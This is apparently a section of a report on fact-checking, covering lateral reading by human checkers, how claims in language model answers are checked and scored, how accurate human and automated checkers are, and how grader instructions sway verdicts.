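In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from two American medical bodies. The American Academy of Pediatrics had 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which had split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, had an estimated 200 to 500. In another task, participants assessed an article on minimumwage.com. A public relations firm for the restaurant and hotel industries ran the site through an institute that called itself nonpartisan. After five minutes, the researchers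 prompted anyone who had not found the institute and gave them three more minutes to find out who was behind the site. In the last task, participants had five minutes to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine students who sued the state of California.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time before leaving the College's page | 32 s | 88 s (8 of 10 left) | 100 s (16 of 25 left) |
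| Quality of verdict on the College, out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Found the public relations firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Average time to find it, among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Average time to find who funded the lawsuit | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |
| Quality of answer about the lawsuit, out of 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable than the College. Five historians equivocated, and 60% of the students preferred the College. The historians read the College's article closely, and seven of them commented on its references, most of which were to real academic journals. Students praised the layout, the official-sounding name and the lack of advertisements.

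The fact-checkers barely read the article at first. They opened new browser tabs to see what other people had written about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this *lateral reading*. One fact-checker left after eight seconds, searched for the College's name, and learned about the split from Wikipedia and the sources it linked to. When he came back to the article, he recognised its advice that schools should single out no group as an objection to protecting gay pupils in particular. He said he would never have known that from the article alone.

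Lateral reading works because the owner of a page controls everything on it. A logo, an abstract and a list of journal references are easy to produce, so an unreliable organisation can have them too. Neither minimumwage.com nor the institute's own site mentioned the public relations firm, so no reader could have discovered it from those sites alone, but a newspaper reporter who had visited the institute had no reason to conceal it.

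On the lawsuit task, unlike the others, students were the fastest to find the funder's name. But 15 of the 25 students never found it or relied on questionable sites, while nine of the ten fact-checkers used at least one well-established source. The fact-checkers spent longer looking through the search results before they clicked on anything. One historian followed the discipline's habit of going straight to the primary source and spent nearly three minutes in a court document that never named the funder.

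The study favours lateral reading to some extent, because the researchers picked sites that concealed their agendas or played them down, and gave points for finding out who was behind them. The groups were also small. Still, two of the historians behaved like the fact-checkers and did well, which suggests that the method matters more than the profession. People can also learn the method. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) added lessons on it to an online college nutrition course, and students read laterally more often afterwards and evaluated websites better.

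### When a language model wrote the text

Everything in a model's answer, including its references, comes from the model, so a checker has at least as much reason to look for evidence elsewhere. But some of the usual steps aren't available. The Atlantic article originally attributed a statement to friends of one source. When the source told Rolzhausen that it came from someone he knew from chat rooms, the author realised at once who he meant and corrected the line. A language model has no reporting notes to consult, and if a checker asks where a claim came from, the model produces another answer that also needs checking. If the model searched the web before answering, the developer can save the pages it retrieved. Otherwise the checker has only the claim to start from when looking for evidence.

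References need particular care because models sometimes invent them. A checker can search a library catalogue for the title and author. If the work doesn't exist, the reference is worthless. If it does, the checker still has to open it, find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the whole claim, because a model can cite a real paper on the right subject that doesn't contain the claim.

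*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes several such failures in answers from PerplexityAI, an early chatbot with web search. One answer wrongly identified King James II as the grandfather of William Waldegrave, a modern British politician. Wikipedia mentioned both men, but it described James II as the grandfather of the first Earl Waldegrave, who lived centuries earlier. A checker who only searched the page for the names would have accepted the claim. In another case, Wikipedia wrongly stated that a film had won its director several awards for a debut, and cited a news article that did not support this. The chatbot repeated the error, and a checker would have had to follow Wikipedia's citation to catch it.

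In the same study, 36.0% of PerplexityAI's supported sentences had citations, compared with 37.6% of its unsupported ones. These early 2023 figures can't be applied to current products, but they illustrate why counting citations is a poor substitute for reading them.

Other errors are in how the claims are connected. Suppose an answer states that a town banned bicycles from its park in 2020, that accidents there fell in 2021, and that the ban therefore made the park safer. The conclusion could be false even if the first two claims are true, for example if the park was closed for most of 2021. If whoever divides up the answer drops the "therefore", nobody will check the inference. Niwa and colleagues used a program to split their answers, and they instructed it, among other things, to spell out causal links that the original sentence had left implicit.

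A missing caveat is harder to find because it isn't on the list of claims to check. An answer might give the correct dose of a medicine but fail to mention that pregnant women should not take it. To notice the omission, a checker has to set the list aside and ask what someone would need to know before acting on the answer.

Facts also go out of date. A claim about who runs a company may have been true when the model's training text was written and false by the time someone reads it. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, so they tied every verdict to the date they collected the evidence. Without a date, a later checker can't tell whether the verdict was wrong or the facts have changed since. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a project that asks chatbots the same questions every day, partly because facts change.

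### From verdicts to a score

One of the questions in the Japanese study was whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. Here is a three-sentence answer whose opening comes from a model in that study and whose remainder is invented:

> Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee. Local fire departments run the service, and the number to dial is 119. The hospital may also charge for treatment, so you should call only in a real emergency.

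A checker would divide it up like this:

| Statement | Verdict | Role in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calling an ambulance normally incurs a fee. | False | Answers the question |
| Local fire departments run the service. | Supported | Background |
| The number to dial is 119. | Supported | Background |
| The hospital may charge for treatment. | Supported | Background |
| You should call only in a real emergency. | Set aside as advice | None |

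For the first verdict, annotators relied on a web page that described ambulances as free to use, and dated the verdict 15 February 2026. The advice at the end is not a claim, although it is less persuasive once the reader knows that the ambulance is free. That leaves four claims, three of them supported. *Claim precision* is the share of claims that the evidence supports:

$$\text{claim precision}=\frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}=\frac{3}{4}=75\%$$

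The answer scores 75% even though it gets the question wrong, and someone who believed it might hesitate to call for help. Small changes to the answer show what else the score leaves out:

| Version of the answer | Claim precision |
|---|---|
| As above | 75% |
| Right about the fee, wrong about the number to dial | 75% |
| Right about the fee, wrong about who runs the service | 75% |
| As above, with four more true details added | 87.5% |
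| Only "The number to dial is 119." | 100% |

A wrong emergency number could lead to a death, while a mistake about which department runs the ambulances would hardly matter, but both errors lower the precision score equally. Adding true details raises the score without correcting anything. The last version gets full marks even though it doesn't answer the question, because omissions don't lower precision.

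Min and colleagues introduced this measure for long model answers in 2023, under the name FActScore. For an answer $y$ with a list of claims $A_y$ and a chosen source $C$, they defined

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{I}[a\text{ is supported by }C],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A model's score is the average of $f(y)$ over the questions it answers, leaving out those it declines.

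To obtain scores from people, the researchers asked three models for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into claims, and human annotators corrected the result. Other annotators, freelancers who had fact-checking experience and had passed a two-hour test, then compared each claim with English Wikipedia. They marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the person. Most biographies contained dozens of claims. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, which a single verdict per sentence would not have shown. The scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, all of which are long obsolete.

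FActScore used Wikipedia as its source, so it measures faithfulness to Wikipedia rather than factual correctness. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for three. They also acknowledged that answers can omit important facts, citing a biography of Mary I of England that made only accurate claims but described her exclusion from the line of succession without explaining how she became queen. They recommended publishing the score alongside the share of questions a model declines and the number of claims per answer.

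*FActScore* gives every claim equal weight, as does its open-source version, *OpenFActScore* (2025). Niwa and colleagues instead had annotators label each claim by its role in answering the question. Only a quarter of the claims answered it directly, so an unweighted score for these answers would mostly measure the accuracy of background material. Separate scores would reveal the problem with the ambulance answer, which gets 0 out of 1 for direct answers and 3 out of 3 for background. They still wouldn't distinguish a wrong emergency number from a wrong department, because both are background to a question about cost. Someone has to judge how much harm each error could do.

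The score also depends on how undecided claims are counted. In the Japanese study, annotators found 929 claims supported and 250 false, and could not decide on 559 from the web pages they had. If undecided claims count as unsupported, as they do in FActScore, claim precision is 929 out of 1,738, or 53%. Leaving them out gives 929 out of 1,179, or 79%. Counting irrelevant claims also changes the score, but by less. ChatGPT's 58.3% includes them in the total, and without them it would have been about 64.5%. Two developers could therefore agree on every verdict for the same answers and still publish very different scores.

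## How accurate human checkers are

The scores in the previous section depend on checkers' verdicts, and checkers get some of them wrong. Many projects measure how often two checkers agree because they can do so without knowing the right answers. As the first section explained, agreement doesn't establish that either checker is right.

Disagreement between two checkers sets a minimum for their average error rate. If they can only answer "true" or "false" and they disagree about a claim, exactly one of them is wrong. Checkers who disagree on 28 of 100 claims have therefore made at least 28 errors in 200 verdicts, an average error rate of at least 14%. Their actual error rate could be much higher, because both may be wrong about any number of the other 72 claims.

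Items with known answers measure checkers' accuracy directly. A project should count the true and false items separately, since a checker who accepts everything will get every true item right and every false one wrong. The items also need to be about as hard as the ordinary claims, or the measured accuracy won't apply to those claims.

### Specialists working alone

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, used items with known answers to test how accurately specialists check "deep research" reports, the long, cited reports that language models compile from web searches. The specialists were PhD students in fields such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health, and each had published in the area as a first author. In pilot work, senior researchers had often been less attuned to fine details than PhD students.

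Each specialist wrote six research questions. Three AI systems produced reports on them, and the specialist picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The test used 15 reports, which at three each implies only about five specialists. When choosing sentences to check, the researchers favoured those that were central to the report or that a program had flagged as likely to be wrong. The specialists judged about 40 sentences from each report, and could mark a sentence as supported only if the evidence covered every factual part of it. They knew they had to pass hidden tests to get full pay.

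Of the 621 sentences, 143 were known-answer items. The researchers had made 120 of these false by altering a real sentence from a report. In one, they changed "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one in every 300. In another, they swapped the findings of two papers on the same subject. In a third, they changed persistence from one of several factors associated with language learners' listening scores to the primary factor. The altered sentences read as smoothly as the originals. The other 23 were narrow claims. A language model and then a person had confirmed that the citations supported them.

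Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden items correctly (87 of 143), despite reporting high confidence. About a month after the main work, the researchers showed them the items and explained how the items were made, and the specialists then agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers. People accept an answer more readily once they have seen it, but this agreement still suggests that the items were not ambiguous and that the specialists had missed errors they were able to recognise.

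The pilot work suggests some reasons. A single difficult claim could take hours to resolve, and a report could contain hundreds. Checkers concentrated well on the first several claims and then got worse. They were also slower and made more mistakes when they moved to a neighbouring topic, such as another branch of language model research.

### Judging disputes

Huang and colleagues then had the specialists go over the claims again with help from software, in a procedure they call *audit-then-score*:

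1. The specialists judge every claim alone. Their verdicts and reasons form the first version of the answer key.
2. A program checks the same claims and produces its own verdicts, with reasons and evidence.
3. Wherever the program's verdict differs from the answer key, a specialist compares the two sets of reasons, and adopts the program's verdict only if its case is stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the answer key. Only then do the researchers score the program against it.

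They repeated steps 2 to 4 three times, each time with a stronger program. The first two programs used GPT-4.1 and the third used GPT-5. The specialists' accuracy on the hidden items rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The researchers didn't tell the specialists how good each program was, only that both the program and their own earlier verdicts could be wrong.

The percentages published for the first of these three rounds convert to the following numbers of hidden items:

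| Before the specialist saw the program's verdict | Specialist ended up right | Specialist ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 0 |
| Specialist wrong, program right | 32 | 8 |
| Specialist right, program wrong | 19 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 16 |

The specialists had been right about 87 items and the program about 104, but together they got 115 right. When they disagreed, the specialists usually changed their answer if the program was right and kept it if they were right themselves. They corrected none of the 16 items that both got wrong, because the procedure sends only disagreements to a specialist. Those errors stay in the answer key until a better program gives a different answer, so the procedure works best with programs that make different mistakes from the people.

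Accuracy depends on specialists judging most of the disputes. When Huang and colleagues recalculated the results as if specialists had judged only a quarter of the disputes in each round, accuracy ended at 76.2%. With three quarters, it reached 89.5%, almost as high as with all of them.

Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same claims again, since every specialist had the software's help and there was no comparison group. The specialists also became more familiar with the reports and evidence as they worked.

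### A test made mostly of false items

The researchers aimed for four unsupported items to every supported one, and the final set had about five. Someone who marked every hidden item as unsupported without reading it would have scored 84% (120 out of 143), compared with the specialists' 60.8%, but would be useless as a checker because they would also reject every true claim.

With this mix, the score mostly measures how often the specialists caught planted errors, so it says little about their accuracy on an ordinary report. Among the other claims in the test set, about 27% were unsupported. The table gives three ways in which the specialists could have got 87 items right, and the accuracy that each would imply on claims with that more usual mix:

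| Supported items accepted | Planted errors caught | Accuracy on hidden items | Accuracy if 27% of claims were unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 of 23 | 64 of 120 (53%) | 60.8% | 87% |
| 18 of 23 | 69 of 120 (58%) | 60.8% | 73% |
| 12 of 23 | 75 of 120 (63%) | 60.8% | 55% |

The specialists missed more than a quarter of the 120 planted errors. They could have caught at most 87, and only if they had wrongly rejected all 23 supported items. By the final round they had 130 items right, so they caught at least 107 planted errors, or 89%. They clearly got better at finding false claims. But they may also have become more suspicious in general, which would raise their score because most of the items were false. The overall score doesn't show whether they also rejected more true claims.

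The planted errors may also differ in difficulty from real ones. The researchers modelled them on mistakes they had seen in real reports, but made each one by changing an existing sentence. A sentence that a model has invented outright may be easier to catch, because a search for its source finds nothing. A claim based on a real but outdated paper may be harder to catch, because the citation supports it. The result is good evidence that specialists miss many subtle errors in long reports, but weaker evidence about how many errors of other kinds they miss.

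### Checkers without specialist knowledge

Most developers can't find a specialist for every topic, so it matters how well non-specialists can do with a search engine. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *GPQA*, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer by searching. Other experts in the same field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got only 34% right, although they could use the web freely and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

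Language models have since overtaken the human experts on these questions, but the result is still relevant to checking because web access did little for people who lacked the background to use what they found. The questions were an extreme case, though, and most claims in chatbots' answers are much easier to look up.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested people on more typical material: 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models gave to users. They recruited 475 people online, without selecting for fact-checking ability, and let them research each sentence on the web. The participants' verdicts were right 75.1% of the time on average. The answer key came from other people, whom the researchers considered high-quality raters, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the key.

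When the researchers later tested people from the same pool, accuracy without assistance had risen to 82.7%, which they attribute to practice. But people in the first test judged about 25 sentences an hour, while those in the later round averaged 13 (across four groups, some of which had help from a model), so some of the gain may have come from spending longer on each sentence.

### Checking with a model's help

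A language model can save a checker time by finding evidence or by explaining why a claim is true or false. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues compared these two kinds of help. They divided 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16 and gave each person 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which people use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. One group saw only the claim, and a second also saw ten Wikipedia passages retrieved by a search program. A third saw the claim with an explanation that GPT-3.5 had generated from the same passages. The fourth saw a pair of explanations, one arguing for the claim and one against it, and the fifth saw both the passages and the single explanation.

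| What people saw | Right when GPT-3.5's explanation was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

(People in the groups without the single explanation are scored on the same two sets of claims, for comparison.)

Overall, people were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation from GPT-3.5. Reading an explanation took about a minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes for the passages. When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than with the claim alone, and worse than chance. GPT-3.5's own verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people would have done slightly better by always copying them.

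Showing people explanations for and against each claim made them less likely to follow a wrong verdict, but also less likely to accept a right one. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins, GPT-3.5 wrote a supporting explanation that repeated the ranking and an opposing one that correctly put him fifth. Some participants believed the supporting one. With both the passages and the explanation, people took as long as with the passages alone and were not significantly more accurate.

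GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but Jain and colleagues found much the same pattern with a newer system. They built an automated checker that searched the web and judged 87.7% of the Gemini sentences correctly. On the 280 sentences it was least confident about, it judged only 60.5% correctly. They then asked people to judge these 280 sentences, showing different groups different parts of the checker's output. People without help judged 69.3% correctly. Those who saw only the checker's search results and the quotations it had selected judged 73.3% correctly, and this was the only form of help that improved accuracy significantly.

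The quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker's verdict, which they were not shown, was right. When the verdict was wrong, the quotations did not lower accuracy (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Showing people the checker's reasoning and verdict as well raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate than people without help when it was wrong. In the later round, when people were more accurate on their own, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing everything, including the checker's confidence, made people less accurate.

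The specialists in the study by Huang and colleagues also saw a program's verdicts and reasons, but in the first round it misled them on only 4 of the 23 items where they had been right and it was wrong. Their knowledge of the subject probably helped. They had also written down their own verdict first, so they could compare the program's reasons with their own judgment, while the crowdworkers saw the explanation before they had decided anything. No experiment here separates the two factors, but asking checkers for a verdict before showing them a model's verdict is a simple precaution.

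### Why agreement differs between tasks

Published figures for agreement between human checkers vary too much for a single typical value to be meaningful. The table compares three studies. The chance agreement column comes from rearranging the kappa formula in the first section, and its values are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Task | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
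|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers (Valjakka and colleagues) | 90% | 50% | 0.81 |
| Health: does the answer include this fact from the review? | 83% | 51% | 0.66 |
| Health: does the review support this statement? | 69% | 36% | 0.52 |
| Scientific claims, all fields | 72% | 60% | 0.30 |
| Scientific claims, arts and humanities only | 73% | 71% | 0.06 |

The health figures come from *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026). Two experts compared models' conclusions with Cochrane reviews, systematic summaries of medical research. For the kappa of 0.52, they judged whether the review supported each statement, contradicted it or did neither. For the 0.66, they answered a yes-or-no question: whether the model's conclusion included each fact from the review's own conclusions. Both tasks measure how faithful the model's conclusions are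 to the review.

The figures for scientific claims come from Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* Two volunteers in each of five broad fields judged a total of 958 claims from paragraphs that models wrote on scientific topics. The volunteers needed only a bachelor's degree in the field, and they used a survey paper and extracts from web searches to judge the claims.

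The gap between 0.52 and 0.30 is mostly due to the labels. Raw agreement was slightly higher for the scientific claims than for the health statements, but the health experts had three options and would have agreed less often by chance, so the same raw agreement gives a higher kappa. Chance matters most for the humanities figure. Two people who each marked about 83% of claims as supported, at random, would agree about 71% of the time, and the two volunteers agreed 73% of the time. They may still have judged most claims correctly, but their agreement is almost no evidence of that.

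The figure for short answers is high because the annotators had a reference answer and often only had to decide whether a name or a date matched it. Scientific claims are harder to judge because they may be true under some conditions and false under others, and the evidence may cover only part of a claim. In the study by Abu Ahmad and colleagues, kappa was 0.57 for claims in the life sciences, where checkers can often point to an experiment. Across all fields, the volunteers also disagreed about which claims were worth checking (kappa 0.29).

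Experience in fact-checking doesn't remove these disagreements. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with such experience judged about 300 claims from models' answers about politics and current events. Their agreement was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The instructions told them to mark a claim as false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and most of the disagreements were about how strictly to apply this rule. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two specialists could find the same government statements and still disagree about whether they amount to "most". In the same project, experts who classified the sources that models cited, for example as scholarly or journalistic, reached 0.83. Since agreement can differ this much between tasks, a project should measure it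 separately for each one.

The news project also provides evidence that specialists can accept claims too easily. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the specialists had marked as true and an automated judge had marked as false. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim had a definite weakness. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The review covered only disputed claims, so it does not give an overall error rate for the specialists. Measuring how often the specialists agreed with each other, however, would not have revealed the errors they shared.

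### Adding more checkers

Having several people check each claim should help, because one person's mistake can be outvoted. Suppose that three checkers are each right 80% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.512+0.384=0.896$$

If three checkers are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, with about half as many errors as a single checker. With five such checkers, the majority would be right 94.2% of the time.

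But checkers, like the readers in the second section, tend to miss the same errors, partly because their searches lead to the same pages. As a simple model of this, suppose that everyone gets a certain share $t$ of claims wrong, perhaps because the top search result is false. To keep each checker's overall accuracy at 80%, let them be right about the remaining claims with probability $q=0.8/(1-t)$, independently of one another. The majority of three is then right with probability

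$$(1-t)\left[q^3+3q^2(1-q)\right].$$

| Claims that everyone gets wrong | One checker | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 10% | 80% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| 15% | 80% | 84.2% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

If everyone gets the same 15% of claims wrong, using three checkers raises accuracy by only 4.2 points instead of 9.6, and two more add almost nothing. Accuracy can't exceed 85%, however many checkers there are. In the last row, all the mistakes are shared, so the checkers always agree and adding more doesn't improve accuracy.

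Majority votes by real checkers are also much less accurate than they would be if the checkers' errors were independent. Jain and colleagues collected an average of 5.5 ratings for each Gemini sentence. Five independent raters who were each right 75.1% of the time would reach about 90% by majority, but the actual majority was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers counted ties as "inaccurate", which may have lowered accuracy somewhat, but much of the shortfall probably came from sentences that most people found hard. The gain from majority voting was larger in a separate test on the 280 difficult sentences, where people had the automated checker's search results and quotations. In that test, individuals were right 75.1% of the time and majorities 84.5%.

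A second checker can also defer to the first, so their verdicts aren't independent. Huang and colleagues saw this in their pilot, where second checkers from slightly different specialisms often went along with the person who knew the topic better. This raised agreement but didn't make the verdicts more likely to be correct. A second opinion is more useful if the second checker can't see the first verdict and has to find their own evidence.

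## Automated fact-checkers and the human checks behind them

A program can also act as a second checker, and it can check far more claims than a developer could pay people to. Most automated fact-checkers work much as people do. A language model lists the claims in an answer, searches for evidence and gives each claim a verdict, and then an ordinary program totals the verdicts. Mistakes carry over from one step to the next. Any claim the model leaves off the list goes unchecked, and if the search misses the right page, a true claim can look unsupported.

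### From search snippets to whole documents

Wei and colleagues introduced a well-known early automated fact-checker, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), in 2024. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. A model splits the answer into single facts and rewrites each one to make sense on its own. It then drops facts irrelevant to the question and checks the rest with a web search.

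SAFE runs five Google searches for each fact but reads only the snippets on the results page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives two examples of errors this can cause. SAFE rejected the claim that the actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. None of the snippets clearly supported the claim, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page do. SAFE also concluded from repetitive and misleading snippets that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations.

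OpenAI used a grader that can browse the web to test GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes the exact instructions. The grader was o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and it worked in two steps:

1. o3 lists the factual claims that are relevant to the question, each as a self-contained sentence. In the example that OpenAI gives it, two sentences about Barack Obama become six claims.
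2. A program divides the list into groups of ten. For each group, another instance of o3 receives the claims, the question and the whole answer. It may run up to three web searches per claim, and marks each claim as true, false or unsure, with links and excerpts as evidence.

Giving o3 the whole answer protects against mistakes in the first step. Under the instructions, o3 should not count an error if the evidence contradicts a claim as listed but not the answer itself. o3 can also mark a claim "unsure" instead of guessing, although OpenAI does not explain in the card how unsure claims affect the published error rate. Neither set of instructions includes a check for missing caveats.

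Huang and colleagues, whose study of specialists appears in the previous section, designed their checker, DeepFact-Eval, for long research reports, where the evidence for one sentence may be spread over a whole paper or several papers. DeepFact-Eval reads the entire report for context, plans varied searches, and summarises the documents it finds. It then asks follow-up questions about each document to recover details the summary left out. If it still lacks enough evidence and the budget allows, it searches again before giving a verdict.

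Huang and colleagues compared several checkers, all running on GPT-4.1, on the 621 sentences that the specialists had judged. One was GPT-Researcher, a general research program that the team adapted for checking.

| Checker | Accuracy | Share of supported sentences it accepted | Share of accepted sentences that were supported | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% | negligible |
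| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten sentences at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | 76.4% | $0.21 |

About 59% of the sentences were supported, so a program that accepted everything would have scored higher than SAFE. SAFE caught roughly four fifths of the unsupported sentences, about as many as DeepFact-Eval did. But it also rejected most of the supported ones, because checkers that rely on snippets often reject a claim when a search fails. GPT-Researcher accepted sentences too readily, when it found documents on roughly the right topic.

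These results probably overstate how well DeepFact-Eval performs. The specialists revised the answer key in three rounds, two of them in response to DeepFact-Eval's verdicts and reasons. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revision can tune a key to a checker's tendencies. They plan a new expert review whenever more than 5% of the verdicts have changed.

### Graders that only read the answer

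Many graders don't search. The developer gives a model the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is right. The model can use only what it learned in training, so its verdict is a plausibility judgment, like that of a human rater who doesn't look anything up.

*SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) compares how the same models grade short answers with and without a web search. The models' verdicts were checked against the majority view of three graduate researchers who had reference answers. When GPT-4o-mini graded its own answers without searching, its agreement with the researchers, measured by kappa, was 0.38 on each of two question sets. With a search, it rose to 0.70 on one and 0.91 on the other. Models that graded without searching mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. For example, the graders accepted Erica Campbell as the singer of the theme song for the television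 show *Half & Half* until a search turned up Melonie Daniels.

Newer models also need evidence to check claims. Niwa and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 judge the claims in their Japanese dataset as supported, false or undecided. The researchers scored the verdicts with macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally and runs from 0 to 1. Random guessing would score about 0.31.

| What the model saw besides the claim | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 |
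|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Extracts from up to ten candidate pages | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| The passage that the human annotators relied on | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Even when given the right passage, the models often disagreed with the annotators. They also did worse on the claims that mattered most, those that directly answered the question. With the text of the relevant page, Sonnet 5 judged 67% of these claims correctly, compared with 77% of background claims.

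A grader can also give too much weight to the answer it is checking. Niwa and colleagues tested four smaller open models with and without the question and full answer around each claim. One model, given the deciding passage, marked 54% of claims as supported when it saw no surrounding answer and 93% when it did, although the instructions told it to judge only the claim. The verdicts of the two commercial models they tested changed much less. OpenAI's grader also sees the whole answer, so a developer using this design should test whether the context sways the model.

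A more detailed prompt can improve a grader almost as much as search does. Findeis and colleagues collected pairs of long factual answers and introduced errors into one answer of each pair. When asked only which answer was better, GPT-4o picked the more accurate one 63% of the time. With a fact-checking tool based on SAFE, it did so 81% of the time. But when a more detailed prompt told GPT-4o to write its own answer first for comparison, it reached 78% without search, and adding the tool raised this only to 80%. Three human annotators picked the right answer about 77% of the time on average, excluding the 18% of cases they called ties.

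### How instructions change the verdicts

A grader may also apply a different standard from the one the developer intends. Valjakka and colleagues gave seven graders two sets of instructions, one for faithfulness to the reference and one for factual correctness. The table shows how four of the graders judged 300 answers from Mistral-7B, a small open model. A human annotator had found 147 correct and 153 wrong.

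| Grader | Correct answers rejected, faithfulness | Wrong answers accepted, faithfulness | Correct answers rejected, correctness | Wrong answers accepted, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 144 | 0 | 40 | 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 117 | 2 | 32 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 | 18 | 24 | 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65 | 43 | 2 | 117 |

A developer relying on GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness instructions would have reported an error rate of 99%, although the annotator found errors in 51% of answers. With the correctness instructions, the reported rate would have been about 59%. Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar results with both sets of instructions. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, rejected too many answers with the faithfulness instructions but accepted most of the wrong ones with the correctness instructions.

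Much of the difference came from true details that the short reference answers didn't include. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra material from answers and graded them again under the faithfulness instructions, the share of correct answers that the grader rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Telling the grader that a detail can be missing from the reference without being false helped, but making the instructions longer did not help consistently.

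The correctness instructions let more wrong answers through than the faithfulness instructions, under which GPT-5.4 missed none because it rejected almost everything. A developer who looked only at missed errors would therefore have preferred the faithfulness instructions. Valjakka and colleagues recommend testing any grader on a small set of human labels before relying on it, and making sure that those labels apply the intended standard.

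### OpenAI's test of its GPT-5 grader

OpenAI did compare one of its graders with people. This grader, separate from the two-step one described above but also with web access, looked for major and minor errors in answers to prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, in the card, shows the error rates. In the chart, gpt-5-thinking, which replaced o3, is the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering, and gpt-5-main, which replaced GPT-4o, is the faster version.

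| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made 65% fewer errors per claim than o3, and 78% fewer of its answers contained a major error. A model can make fewer errors per answer just by making fewer claims, which the last column helps to rule out as the only explanation. gpt-5-main made fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o, but its error rate per claim was also lower, so brevity doesn't account for the whole improvement.

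The two-step grader found lower error rates on its public test questions, which asked for biographies or detailed accounts of objects and concepts. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* reports rates between 0.7% and 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking on the three question sets, and between 4.5% and 5.7% for o3. Without browsing, the rates on biographies rose to 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking and 24.2% for o3, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. Because o3 was also the grader, it graded its own answers in these comparisons.

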